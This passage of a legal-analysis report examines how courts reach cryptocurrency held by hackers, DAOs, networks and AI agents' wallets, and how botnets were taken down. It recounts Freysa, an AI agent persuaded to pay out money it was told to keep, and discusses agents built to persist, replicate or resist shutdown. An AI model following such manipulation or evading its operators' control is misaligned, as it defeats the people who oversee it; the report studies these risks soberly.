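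The DAO had already approved the original transfer, with 90.96% in favour, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). That plan would have sent the ether to a wallet requiring signatures from three of four organisations. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) replaced it with a proposal that followed the judge's order. Under the new proposal, the court would deal with one American company instead of a scattered group of token holders or four organisations that might disagree.

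On 13 May Garnett declined to rush the rest of the case. Aave had warned that a continued freeze could set off a chain of losses for its users, but she found it had not shown that this harm was actual and imminent. OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave’s Bid to Unlock $71M in Frozen* (2026) describes six legal questions she asked both sides, including whether the difference between fraud and theft matters. Another was whether to impose a constructive trust, which could put the theft's victims ahead of North Korea's other creditors. She also asked whether Aave or Arbitrum could identify those victims and pay each a proportionate share. If the loss was $230 million, the highest estimate of Aave's bad debt, $71 million would pay them about 31 cents on the dollar.

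She set the next hearing for 5 June. She had ruled on where the ether could be moved but not on who would get it.

### Why a rescue attracts court orders

The creditors had judgments against a state that ignores American courts, and the stolen ether was at an address that only the thief could sign for. The council's power to move the ether didn't help the creditors until the council used it. Three days after the theft, the council moved the ether to an address that Arbitrum's token holders governed, and lawyers could find some of those people. The creditors' lawyers served their notice ten days later.

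This may be happening again on a larger scale. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that the council moved more ether and some of Arbitrum's own tokens on 30 October, the day after the Binance theft. On 1 December an Abu Dhabi judge approved a six-week deadline for handing over assets from the theft, and Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) lists the Arbitrum Foundation among those affected.

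A court would find it harder to make the council act than to make it wait. Nine of the 12 members have to sign an intervention, so any four can block it by refusing. Members may live in different countries, and some might risk contempt on principle. The New York notice demanded only that nobody move the ether.

The Good Samaritan argument has some merit here, because a council that expects lawsuits after each rescue may rescue fewer people. But Garnett's order protected the voters, and a council member who had done nothing might have faced complaints from the theft's victims instead. Travers Smith notes that intervening also carries a risk: if investigators trace stolen money to the wrong address, the innocent owner might sue both the person who received the money and the council that moved it.

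### The English order against Oasis

An English court had already ordered a company to use this kind of power. In February 2022, a hacker stole about $320 million from Wormhole, another bridge between blockchains. Jump Crypto, a trading company that backed Wormhole, replaced the stolen ether. The hacker later used an application called Oasis to put some of the proceeds into "vaults", smart contracts that hold collateral for loans.

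The hacker had also signed up for Oasis's automation service, which could buy or sell collateral when the price changed. The service's contracts needed authority over the hacker's vaults to do this, and Oasis could upgrade those contracts if four of 12 key holders signed. In February 2023, security researchers showed Oazo Apps, the company behind Oasis, that anyone able to upgrade the contracts could take the collateral out.

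An affiliate of Jump Crypto went to the High Court in London, which ordered Oazo to help recover the assets. The hacker could still sign transactions throughout, but on 21 February 2023 the key holders gave the necessary access, and the vaults' collateral and debts were moved to new vaults outside the hacker's control. The collateral was worth roughly $225 million, and Jump's side repaid about $78 million of loans secured on it.

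Oazo had an address in the court's jurisdiction and could carry out the order. Yuen has not been able to find a party that meets both conditions. It is easy to read too much into the result, though. Travers Smith understands that Oazo's ability to move the assets was not a deliberate feature, and the decision is unreported, so there is little public reasoning for another judge to follow. The hacker had also chosen to use the automation service, and Oazo could not have moved ether held in an ordinary wallet.

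If a flaw in a smart contract lets the company that runs it comply with such an order by taking a thief's collateral, the same flaw may let the company take anyone's. A responsible company would fix the flaw quickly, and a court could then no longer order the company to use it. A company that left the flaw open for the next court order would be exposing its honest customers to theft.

### Changing a whole network

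On some networks, the people who approve transactions can intervene together. On Sui, these people are called validators, and their votes count in proportion to the coins they and their supporters have committed. In May 2025, a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, a trading service on Sui. The thief moved about $60 million to Ethereum, but validators trapped about $162 million by refusing transactions from the thief's addresses.

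Sui needs approval from validators with at least two-thirds of the voting power, so if a share *s* refuses a transaction, it fails when

1 − *s* < 2/3,

that is, when *s* is more than one-third. Returning the money took more agreement than freezing it. Validators and their supporters voted, with about 91% of the voting power in favour, and then adopted software that let a designated address move the thief's coins into a wallet shared by several organisations.

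In 2016, when Ethereum was a year old, a hacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts on the network, and drained about 3.6 million ether, then worth between $50 million and $60 million. The fund's rules prevented the hacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. In that time, developers wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that transferred the ether to a contract from which investors could get their money back.

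Most people who ran the network installed the new version in July 2016, which removed the hacker's coins from their ledger. Others refused because they believed the code should be final, and kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic, where the hacker still had the coins. Travers Smith notes that Ethereum Classic never attracted as large a following.

No court ordered either intervention. A judge who wanted to order a similar one would have to decide whom to name in the order. Sui has a little over a hundred validators, many of them companies that publish their names, and orders against validators with a third of the voting power could in principle freeze an address. Ethereum has far more node operators, and many are anonymous. If some obeyed a court and others didn't, the network could split again, and the claimant would get the assets only on the ledger kept by the operators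 who obeyed.

### Do people who could change a network have to?

All of these people intervened either voluntarily or because a court ordered them to. In *Tulip Trading v van der Laan*, a company argued that Bitcoin's developers had a legal duty to help it.

Tulip Trading, a Seychelles company associated with Craig Wright, said that hackers had got into Wright's home computer in 2020 and that it had lost the keys to about 111,000 bitcoin, worth more than $4 billion when it sued. Tulip wanted the developers of Bitcoin, and of three networks that had split off from it, to write software that would restore its control of the coins. The developers were mostly outside England, so Tulip first had to show the English court that there was a serious issue to be tried.

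The High Court held in March 2022 that it had not. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, owes loyalty to the person whose affairs they manage. The judge, Mrs Justice Falk, thought developers could hardly owe loyalty to one owner if helping that owner might harm others, including someone with a rival claim to the same coins. The developers were also a changing group who had never promised to keep working on the software.

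In February 2023 the Court of Appeal reversed her decision. Lord Justice Birss, who wrote the leading judgment, accepted that Tulip's claim would require a significant development of the law, but found a realistic argument for it:

1. The developers decide which changes enter the network's main software, and can reject changes that other people propose.
2. Owners of bitcoin have to rely on that software and can't change it themselves.
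3. The developers therefore make decisions on the owners' behalf about the owners' property.
4. People who have that kind of power over someone else's property may be fiduciaries.
5. A fiduciary's duty may sometimes require action, which here could mean writing code to move an owner's coins to safety.

The developers objected to the first step, saying that Bitcoin is decentralised and that anyone can decline to run their software or publish a competing version. Tulip said that a small group was in charge. The appeal judges could not settle that without evidence, so they let the case proceed towards a trial.

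Tulip dropped the case before trial, after the 2024 ruling in a separate dispute against Wright's claim to have invented Bitcoin. The judge in that dispute also found that Wright had forged documents on a large scale. English courts have ruled only that developers might owe owners a duty.

Tulip's case shows why a court would have to decide who owned the bitcoin before it asked developers to write code. Nearly 80,000 of the 111,000 bitcoin were at an address that holds coins stolen from Mt. Gox. Noah Doe had also listed that address as abandoned. Developers who accepted the word of Tulip, Wright's company, could have given it bitcoin that belonged to the victims of the theft.

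If a court found ownership proved, a duty would help a victim with money on Arbitrum much more than one with bitcoin. Travers Smith, which acted in the Tulip case, thinks the answer in each dispute will depend on how much control people actually have, whatever they call their organisation. Nine council members can change Arbitrum immediately. Bitcoin's developers can write new software, but it has no effect until enough of the people who run the network install it. Even if the developers had owed Yuen a duty and had written a program to return his 2,323 coins, he would still have had to wait for those people to install it.

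### When the software has no owner

Tornado Cash accepts deposits of a fixed size, such as 1 or 100 ether, into a shared pool. Each depositor keeps a secret code and can later use it to withdraw the same amount to a new address. The smart contract checks that somebody made a matching deposit without revealing who it was. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up the power to change the pools' main contracts, so nobody can now pause them, block a customer or switch them off.

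The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder billions of dollars. This made it illegal for Americans to use its smart contracts. Joseph Van Loon and five other users sued. They accepted that the Treasury could punish the hackers, but argued that it had no power to sanction the unchangeable contracts.

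The statute the Treasury relied on lets it block "property" in which a foreign person or country has an interest. In *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury*, decided in November 2024, the Fifth Circuit held that the unchangeable smart contracts were not property, because nobody can exclude others from them as an owner can. The Treasury also argued that the software counted as a contract or a service, both of which its own definition of property includes. The judges answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and that a tool which runs without human effort is not a service.

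The ruling protected only contracts that nobody can change, and a stolen coin inside a pool is still property. The judges acknowledged that criminals were using Tornado Cash but left it to Congress to update a 1977 law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The ruling fits the English and American definitions of control. If control means being able to exclude other people or permit them access, nobody controls these contracts, and there is nobody a court could order to hand them over. The sanctions had deterred many law-abiding users, but the court observed that anyone with an internet connection could still use the contracts while the ban was in force.

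Giving up upgrade power also has a downside for users. When the Ethereum Foundation warned about Tornado Cash's cryptography in 2026, it could only tell people to withdraw their money, because no one could repair the pools.

### The people around the code

In 2023, prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm's lawyers said he had no control over the pools and could not stop anyone from using them. Prosecutors focused on what he and his colleagues did control, particularly the website through which most customers used the service, and on the money they made from it.

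In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of the licensing conspiracy, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two charges. The following month, Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. Even if the conviction stands, it does not affect the contracts, but it may discourage other developers from running websites for similar services.

Groups that govern by token votes are easier to pursue. In 2021 the founders of bZeroX transferred control of their trading software to a DAO, later called Ooki DAO. One founder had told supporters that if regulators asked for compliance, the founders could do nothing because they had given everything to the community. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, sued the DAO anyway.

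The regulator served the DAO through a help chat on its website and a post on its forum, a method that creditors of North Korea later used with Arbitrum. In December 2022, a federal judge in California ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association that could be sued. The judge also had the regulator serve the two founders, who still held tokens. Nobody defended the case, and in June 2023 the judge imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the DAO's website to close.

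In *Samuels v Lido DAO*, Andrew Samuels sued wealthy investors behind a DAO that lets people earn rewards on their ether without running their own equipment. He had lost money on Lido's LDO token and claimed that Lido should have registered it as a security. In November 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria allowed claims to continue against three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. He reasoned that, if Samuels's allegations were true, Lido was a general partnership and the firms had helped run it enough to count as partners. He dismissed the claim against a fourth investor, whose alleged involvement was much smaller.

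The court was deciding only whether the complaint made sense, not whether its allegations were true. The decision still gives large token holders a reason to care what their DAO does, since a partner can owe all of a partnership's debt. A creditor with a $10 million judgment could try to collect all of it from one investment firm instead of pursuing thousands of anonymous voters. Some American states let a DAO register as a legal entity to limit this risk, and registration also gives the courts an official address for it.

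### Who would keep an upgrade power?

The strongest support for governing through law comes from what Arbitrum's token holders did in May. More than 90% of their votes had gone to sending the ether to the relief fund, and they had the technical power to send it, but they rewrote the plan after lawyers posted a notice on a forum. If technical control always defeated a court, they would have had no reason to change the plan. The Ooki DAO and Lido cases suggest that courts can still reach the people behind a program when they give up a company structure, although the remedies in those cases were money and the closure of a website.

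The events of April give more support to the case for technical power. The council moved the ether without waiting for a court to decide who owned it, and the later legal argument was about money that might otherwise have disappeared. Tornado Cash also supports the descriptive version of the argument. For more than two years, sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the pools, but the pools kept running.

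Oasis is the best evidence for building legal orders into wallets and networks, because a judge's order was carried out through an upgrade power against a thief who had the key. The same method could work on an AI agent whose key is sealed inside hardware. If the agent kept its ether on Arbitrum, nine council members could move it without the cooperation of the agent or its operator. But these cases also show that if designers keep an upgrade power, courts, creditors and thieves may all try to use it. Some designers will therefore give it up, as the developers of Tornado Cash did, unless legislation requires them to keep it.

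Giving up control of a program still leaves it open to change through the network that runs it. The people who run Ethereum could alter Tornado Cash's pools if enough of them installed software that did so, much as they did to The DAO in 2016. A supposedly unchangeable contract on Arbitrum is even less protected from change, because nine people are enough to override the network it runs on.

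## Who controls the wallet of an AI agent?

A creditor with a claim against an AI agent's operator will normally start with the operator, even though nine people can override the owner of a wallet on Arbitrum. What the operator can do in response to a court order depends on how they set up the agent's wallet, which is a separate matter from how freely the agent can act. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into four levels, from advisers that can't make payments to agents that manage a portfolio with no human approval of each transaction. An agent at the highest level could still spend from an ordinary exchange account, which the exchange can freeze.

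### Five arrangements

If the wallet is an account at a custodian, the agent's software logs in through an API and sends the custodian payment requests. The custodian holds the private key and can refuse a request. The operator can cancel the agent's login without losing their own.

A smart-contract wallet can accept an owner key that lets the operator do anything and an agent key that can only make payments the contract's rules allow. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single private key controls an ordinary Ethereum account, which can't have rules of its own. Anyone who gives an agent that key gives it control of everything in the account. Bitcoin's built-in rules can require several signatures or a waiting period, but they can't keep a running total of the day's spending, so an operator who wants a daily limit needs a service that checks the total before it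 signs.

Such a service or a person can act as a co-signer. If the agent and the co-signer must both sign, the co-signer can freeze the wallet by refusing to sign, but the money is stuck if either key is lost. The operator can avoid this by keeping a spare key and letting any two of the three sign, but this makes the wallet harder to freeze. An operator who can also read the agent's key can then move the money without the co-signer, whatever a court has told the co-signer to do.

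The crudest arrangement is to store an unencrypted key on the operator's server. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) found that uAgents, a framework from Fetch.ai, kept wallet keys in an unencrypted file, where any program able to read the folder could copy them. This is dangerous for the operator, but it also makes the keys easy to obtain for officers who seize the server.

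Protected hardware generates a sealed key and keeps it where no person can read it. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) says that even the company running the machine can't look inside, though outsiders can get cryptographic proof of which program it is running. Someone may still be able to use a key that nobody can read. Turnkey, a wallet company, keeps customers' keys in protected hardware and signs when a customer sends an authorised instruction, so the customer could pay a court judgment as easily as someone with a plain key.

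| Arrangement | Who can spend | Who can stop the agent's payments | Who can read the key | Who can recover the funds | Order most likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account at a custodian | The agent, the operator and the custodian | The operator or the custodian | The custodian | The operator, after proving their identity, or the custodian | A freezing or payment order served on the custodian |
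| Smart-contract wallet with a limited key | The agent within its limits, the operator without limits | The operator | The operator | The operator | An order that the operator revoke the agent's key and transfer the funds |
| Wallet needing a second signature | The agent and the co-signer together | The co-signer, unless a spare key can replace its signature | Each holder, though the operator can often read the agent's key too | The operator and the co-signer together | An order that the co-signer refuse to sign, then an order that both pay |
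| Plain key on the operator's server | The agent, the operator and anyone with a copy | The operator, by moving the funds first | The operator, some staff, and any intruder or officer who gets into the server | Anyone with a copy | A transfer order, key compulsion or seizure of the server |
| Sealed key in protected hardware | The program inside the hardware | Whoever can instruct, change or switch off the program, if anyone | Nobody | Whoever can tell the program to pay, if anyone | A transfer order if the operator can still instruct the program, otherwise an order to an issuer |

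A creditor should care most about who can recover the funds, because that person can pay. Stopping an agent only preserves the money. If only the agent's program can use a sealed key, destroying the program may leave nobody able to recover the money.

### Caps, approved payees, expiry and revocation

Xia and colleagues describe a wallet's permissions as a function that takes the agent, the proposed transaction and the current state of the blockchain, and returns "allow" or "deny". A typical limited key might permit a payment of *a* dollars to payee *y* at time *t* only if:

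- *S* + *a* ≤ *C*, where *S* is what the agent has already spent in the period and *C* is the cap
- *y* is on the list of approved payees
- *t* is before the key's expiry date
- the operator has not revoked the key

How much an agent can spend in a short period depends on how its spending cap defines a day. If a $500 daily cap resets at midnight, an agent can spend $500 at 11:59 pm and another $500 two minutes later. Capping spending over any 24-hour period prevents this, but the smart contract has to store more of the payment history.

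A list of approved payees stops the agent from sending money to a thief's address. But if the list includes a trading service, the agent may still be able to swap a stablecoin for a token that nobody can freeze.

Expiry ends the agent's power even if nobody does anything. Revocation needs a transaction from the owner key, and the agent can keep spending until the network processes it. On Ethereum, a wallet can also authorise another contract to collect tokens from it later, and that authorisation survives after the operator revokes the key that granted it. To comply fully with a freezing order, an operator would have to cancel those authorisations as well.

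A judge could use the same settings to write a more precise order. English freezing orders usually let a defendant pay ordinary living or business expenses. If an agent buys data for a company, the court could order the operator to lower the agent's spending cap to $500 a day and approve only existing suppliers. But an operator with the owner key can undo these limits on the agent. If the court distrusts the operator, it would do better to require a co-signer and make sure the operator has no spare key.

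Lawyers also can't assume that two wallets described as "limited" work alike. Xia and colleagues found that only two of the 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI or agents were final, although developers often use drafts. Researchers disagree about what the standards do. Mao and colleagues say ERC-8004 provides spending limits and revocation, while Xia and colleagues describe it as a set of registries for agents' identities and reputations. If the second description is right, an ERC-8004 registration is no evidence that an agent's wallet has a spending limit.

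### What operators use

Nobody appears to have measured how common each arrangement is. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) compares how more than 20 systems are designed to handle custody, but it does not count their users.

The available counts measure registrations and wallet activity, not who controls the wallets. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 386,665 identities registered under ERC-8004 in August 2026. Many may not belong to a working agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that in May only 29.3% of registrations on Ethereum and 26.9% on Base had a valid registration file, compared with 83.3% on BNB Smart Chain. Jin and colleagues also sampled 605 wallets linked to agents that advertise services to other software, of which 445 had sent at least one transaction between January and the start of August.

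The ledger shows whether an address belongs to a smart contract, but not whether an ordinary key is kept in a file, with a custodian or inside protected hardware. A proper survey would require asking operators or inspecting their software.

Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, made by 16,892 buyers and worth $639,049 in total. That is about 5.5 cents a payment and $38 a buyer. With so little at stake, many operators are likely not to bother with anything better than a plain key.

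Developers seem to be moving away from plain keys when something goes wrong. Jin and colleagues examined how projects dealt with reported faults and found that where an agent could exceed its authority, developers isolated the signing key and added permission checks or a request for confirmation. This is mildly encouraging, though only 54.5% of all the faults they examined got a substantive response.

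### Agents that paid the wrong person

Freysa, an AI agent, guarded a pool of money in a public contest in November 2024. Its instructions were never to pay the money out, and entrants paid a fee for each attempt to persuade it to do so. After 481 failed attempts, an entrant convinced Freysa that its function for sending money was meant for receiving it, and Freysa transferred about $47,000. Hu and Rong note that people could override its decisions about the money only by persuading it. The winner had followed the contest's rules, so nobody had a legal claim to recover the money. The same trick against a company's purchasing agent would be fraud. A list of approved payees enforced by a smart contract would probably have blocked the transfer, because the contract would have applied the list whatever the entrant argued.

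In March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that posts about crypto markets, sent 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000, to a stranger. Its operators said that an intruder had got into the dashboard they used to run it and queued fake requests, so the intruder didn't have to outwit the AI. A cap of one ether a day, which only a separately stored owner key could raise, would have saved nearly all of the money if the operators had noticed the theft within a day or two.

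Money can also be lost without theft. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* describes a bug in uAgents that made two random keys when an agent first started. The agent used one key and saved the other. When it restarted, it loaded the saved key and got a new address, and any money sent to the old address was lost. The operator would still own that money, but no court order could recover it, because no copy of the old address's key existed.

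### What happened at Spore.fun

A team at Phala Network, which rents out protected hardware, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024 as an experiment in agents that cover their own expenses. Hu and Rong followed it for four months and interviewed two of its developers for *Spore in the Wild* (2025). Each agent had its own wallet with a sealed key. The agent issued a crypto token, promoted it on the social network X, and used the proceeds to rent computing power. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token didn't reach that value in time, the agent was supposed to destroy itself and leave its remaining money to a common treasury.

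The agents produced 13 offspring over four generations. By 18 May 2025 only the original agent was still alive, with $114,072 in its wallet.

Automated traders did much of the damage by buying new tokens the moment an agent launched them, and the developers had to write several defences. Spammers found they could make an agent repeat an insult by sending it many times, because the software stored every reply it received. X limited each account to 2,400 posts a day and could suspend accounts. The sealed keys protected against direct theft of the agents' money but not against these other problems.

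Hu and Rong give conflicting accounts of whether Spore.fun's developers could stop its agents. In 2025 they wrote that the developers had a "kill switch" that could end any agent at will. In *Sovereign Agents* they wrote that even the original developers could not terminate an agent or get its private key. The earlier account is more credible for the period it covers because it drew on interviews with the developers, whereas the later paper mentions Spore.fun only briefly as an illustration. Both could be accurate if the developers gave up the switch in the meantime.

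If the switch existed, a court could have ordered the developers to use it, but stopping the original agent would not by itself have paid anyone the $114,072. A creditor would have needed the program to send its balance somewhere before it shut down. The rule for failed agents was designed to do roughly that, so a creditor might have been paid if a court had issued an order to trigger the rule and another against whoever ran the common treasury.

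Designers could also build in a delayed way to recover access. For example, the hardware could release a wallet's key to the operator after a fixed period. The operator could not obey a transfer order until then, but a judge could order them in advance to make the transfer once they had the key.

### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

Allen and colleagues list this idea among the misconceptions in their survey. They distinguish an agent's ability to make its own decisions from its ability to resist tampering and shutdown, and a wallet improves neither. It lets the agent pay without waiting for approval, which they call automation, but the operator can still shut down the servers the agent runs on. They add that agents can use conventional financial accounts in the same way, so this automation doesn't require a blockchain.

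Qu and colleagues, who expect self-sustaining agents soon, agree with much of this. In their scheme, an agent that earns enough to cover its costs is only at the second of four levels. Anyone who can shut down its host can still disable it, however much money it has. At the third level, the agent can set up copies of itself elsewhere, and at the fourth it can also change its own methods when a platform blocks it. They concede that no agent has reached the fourth level, so the disagreement is mostly about what will happen next.

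Some descriptions of existing agents read as if that future had already arrived. *The algorithmic principal* describes Luna, an agent that hires people and manages treasuries worth millions of dollars, as an economic principal in its own right. EigenCloud's *The sovereign AI agent era is here* advertises a cartoonist agent that "earns for its survival", though human contributors help it improve. An agent can have a large treasury and a steady income under any of the five wallet arrangements, and in four of them a person or company can usually still take control of the money.

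Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* applies a stricter test of sovereignty. It argues that the rogue agents in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, were not sovereign, because they didn't copy themselves or try to obtain other computers to run on. It still predicts that truly sovereign agents will emerge "sooner or later".

Agents that have tried to support themselves have had trouble earning money. In *OpenLife* (2026), a long-running experiment with agents that try to persist, mass posting drew little response and the agents' ways of earning were blocked. More capable models should do better work, but they would still need customers and access to platforms. Qu and colleagues reply that controls of this kind will make self-sustaining agents rarer but not impossible, and that a few could do a lot of harm.

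They also suggest giving authorities the power to freeze or seize such an agent's funds. Circle can already freeze USDC. A law could grant authorities this power over bitcoin under a sealed key, but nobody could exercise it.

### Agents that outlive their operators

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers agents whose operators die, lose their keys or belong to a DAO whose members become inattentive. Nothing on the blockchain changes when this happens, so the wallet keeps paying. If the money runs out, the agent stops, but anyone could revive it decades later by topping up the wallet.

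The operator's choice of wallet determines how serious a problem their death causes. An executor can deal with an exchange account much as with a bank account, by showing the exchange a death certificate and proof of authority. If the agent has a limited key that the operator must renew every seven days, it stops spending within a week of the operator's death, although the executor still needs the owner key to get the money out. If the agent has a plain key, it can keep spending until somebody stops paying for its server, and the agent may be the one paying.

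If the key is sealed, the executor may have legal control of the money but no way to sign transactions. A creditor is still better off with an executor than with an operator who has vanished, because a court can order the executor to search for passwords and to pay the debt from the rest of the estate.

Hu and Fangting imagine a remedy, a fictional Ethereum standard dated 2035 that would require every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. The heir would take over once a registry recorded the owner's death. They also describe ways to defeat the standard. Thieves could bribe the people who certify deaths and inherit a living person's agents. The heir to a valuable agent would also have a motive to murder its owner. An agent might hire people to pose as its owner, so that it always had one on paper. This last scenario is speculative, but people could forge death certificates without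 any advance in AI.

A wallet can avoid the registry by sending its contents to an heir if the operator hasn't signed anything for a set period, such as a year. But an operator who is in a coma or in jail for contempt might accidentally lose the money to the heir, and a creditor would then have to pursue the heir as well.

### What a creditor could collect from a $1 million agent

Suppose a court has ordered an operator to pay a debt of $1 million, and the operator's only assets are those its agent holds. The agent has $200,000 in an exchange account. Its wallet, controlled by plain keys, holds $400,000 in a stablecoin, $300,000 in bitcoin, and $100,000 in ether on a network with a security council. The exchange and the stablecoin's issuer both obey the court.

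| Asset | Operator complies | Operator refuses | Operator cannot be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 in a stablecoin | $400,000 | Frozen, with payment only if the issuer replaces the tokens | Frozen, with payment only if the issuer replaces the tokens |
| $300,000 in bitcoin | $300,000 | Nothing, unless the operator gives in or officers find the key | Nothing, unless officers find the key |
| $200,000 at an exchange | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
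| $100,000 in ether | $100,000 | Nothing, unless the council acts | Nothing, unless the council acts |
| **Payment the creditor can count on** | **$1,000,000** | **$200,000** | **$200,000** |
| **Most they could get without the keys** | **$1,000,000** | **$700,000** | **$700,000** |

The last two columns look alike because they leave out the court's power over a person. To include it, suppose there is a 50% chance that the issuer will replace the frozen tokens and a 10% chance that the council will move the ether. The second figure is low because Arbitrum's council acted after thefts, and an unpaid debt is a much weaker reason to override a network. If the operator has vanished and nobody finds the keys, the creditor can expect on average

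$200,000 + 0.5 × $400,000 + 0.1 × $100,000 = $410,000.

If the operator is present but refuses, let *q* be the chance that the threat of jail changes their mind. The creditor's expected recovery is then

*q* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *q*) × $410,000.

With *q* at 60%, this comes to $764,000. Having someone to threaten is therefore worth $354,000 to the creditor, more than all the bitcoin.

These figures depend on the wallet's design and the assets it holds. If every payment needed a co-signer's approval and there were no spare key, an order to the co-signer would freeze the full $800,000 in the wallet, including the bitcoin. If instead the agent exchanged its stablecoin for bitcoin before the freeze, the expected recovery from a vanished operator would fall from $410,000 to $210,000.

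If the key is sealed, the operator may be present and willing to pay but unable to make the program do so. The creditor then has no better chance of recovering the assets in the wallet than if the operator had vanished. But the court can still question the operator, pursue any future income, and decide whether someone who caused their own inability to pay can rely on it as a defence.

If the operator has vanished and the unencrypted keys are on a rented server, finding that server could be worth $590,000 to the creditor, who could otherwise expect to recover $410,000 of the $1 million debt. If the keys are sealed, officers could seize the server and still be unable to sign a payment.

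## Can courts reach the servers and accounts an AI agent runs on?

An AI agent with a sealed key still needs computing power, a model to choose its actions, a network address, and accounts with the websites where it works or shops. Companies supply most of these, and they can cut off service without knowing any private key. A court order to a supplier doesn't pay a creditor, but it may stop the agent from spending the money while the creditor looks for a way to collect it.

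Such orders can work fast, as two cases show. In April 2011 American authorities took over Coreflood, a network of computers that criminals had infected and controlled remotely (a botnet). In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two AI models.

| What the agent needs | Who can cut it off | Order that binds them | How quickly it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The cloud company or the server's owner | Seizure warrant or injunction | Five Coreflood servers seized on the first day |
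| A hosted model | The company that runs the model | Injunction or export licence requirement | Two Anthropic models withdrawn within hours |
| Network addresses | The host, or the registry for a domain name | Seizure warrant or injunction | 29 Coreflood domain names covered by one warrant and seized in the same operation |
| Accounts | The platform, email provider or exchange | Injunction or warrant | Some funds frozen within minutes of the Binance theft, before any court order |

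These times do not include the time it takes to find the supplier. Coreflood had probably operated for nearly a decade before anyone seized its servers, according to the Department of Justice.

An agent can also replace some of these things more easily than others. It doesn't need a domain name if it only buys data and posts on other people's websites. A new server comes with a new IP address. A new account is harder to get where the platform checks identity documents, because the agent has none of its own.

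Unlike a government, a creditor can't apply for a seizure warrant, but it can ask for an injunction. Microsoft did this in 2010, when it persuaded a federal court in Virginia to order the shutdown of 277 domain names that the Waledac botnet used. American injunctions ordinarily bind only the parties and people who knowingly act with them, so a creditor should get an order that names the host. The order should also require the host to preserve the server's contents, which may include the only copy of a wallet's key.

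### How a court took over Coreflood

The Coreflood program recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords, and had infected more than two million computers. Each infected computer regularly contacted a command server for instructions. If the server didn't respond, the program kept running and collecting data, so seizing the servers alone would not have stopped it.

Prosecutors in Connecticut sued 13 unnamed defendants for wire fraud, bank fraud and illegal interception of communications. They also got warrants for the servers and domain names, and a temporary restraining order that let the government reply to infected computers in the United States with a command to stop the malware. Two federal statutes, sections 1345 and 2521 of Title 18, allow injunctions against continuing fraud and illegal interception. The *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* in a later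 case, against the Kelihos botnet, cites both.

On 12 April 2011 officers seized five command servers and replaced them with substitutes. By 22 April the daily signals from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States and by more than 75% abroad, according to the US government's *Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). The signals are only a rough measure of the botnet's size, because a computer sends more of them if it restarts often.

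Computers abroad never received the instruction to stop, so something else caused most of the decline there. The government attributed it to antivirus companies catching up with Coreflood once it could no longer update itself. American victims had also received more warnings from the FBI. The instruction may therefore have done little to shrink the botnet, but it protected people while they cleaned their machines. One hospital network, with about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers infected, could investigate the damage instead of rushing to stop further losses.

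The instruction stopped working whenever a computer restarted, so the government asked for more time. The US District Court for the District of Connecticut issued its *Preliminary Injunction* (2011) on 25 April. Owners could opt out, and the FBI planned to uninstall Coreflood only with their written consent. Krebs on Security reports the Electronic Frontier Foundation's view that sending commands to private computers was still "an extremely sketchy action to take".

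An agent that relies on a hosted model is easier to stop than Coreflood, which kept running until it received a stop command. The agent can't choose its next step once the model's provider stops responding to its requests.

### Warrants for computers in unknown places

Traditionally, an American magistrate judge could authorise searches only within their own district, with a few exceptions. This was a problem when investigators did not know where a computer was. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* notes that the problem had become more pressing as more people hid their location online.

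An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, in force since 1 December 2016, relaxed the limit in two situations. A judge may now issue a warrant for a remote search if someone has used technology to conceal the computer's location, or if the investigation concerns a botnet that has damaged computers in five or more districts (Coppage, *The New Rule 41*). The amendment also requires officers to make reasonable efforts to give a copy of the warrant to the person whose property they searched (Advisory Committee on the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, 2015).

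The concealment provision could cover an agent that hides where it runs. The botnet provision would cover an agent that broke into other people's computers, but probably not one that rents servers in 20 districts and pays its bills, since it hasn't damaged anything. For the rented servers, officers would serve a warrant on each host in the usual way. The rule determines which American judge can issue a warrant, and gives that judge no power over a server known to be in another country.

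### What happened when the operators stayed free

In August 2023 the FBI and police in several countries took over Qakbot, a botnet that ransomware gangs used to get into companies' networks. Under warrants from a federal court in California, the FBI made infected computers uninstall the malware. Investigators had identified more than 700,000 infected computers worldwide, including about 200,000 in the United States. They also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency.

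The operation took the infected computers out of the group's control, but the authorities announced no arrests. In December 2023 Microsoft reported new phishing emails that carried Qakbot. In May 2025 American prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov, a Moscow resident whom they accused of leading the group. They said that he and his associates had continued to attack companies by other methods after the takedown, and they sought forfeiture of more than $24 million in cryptocurrency.

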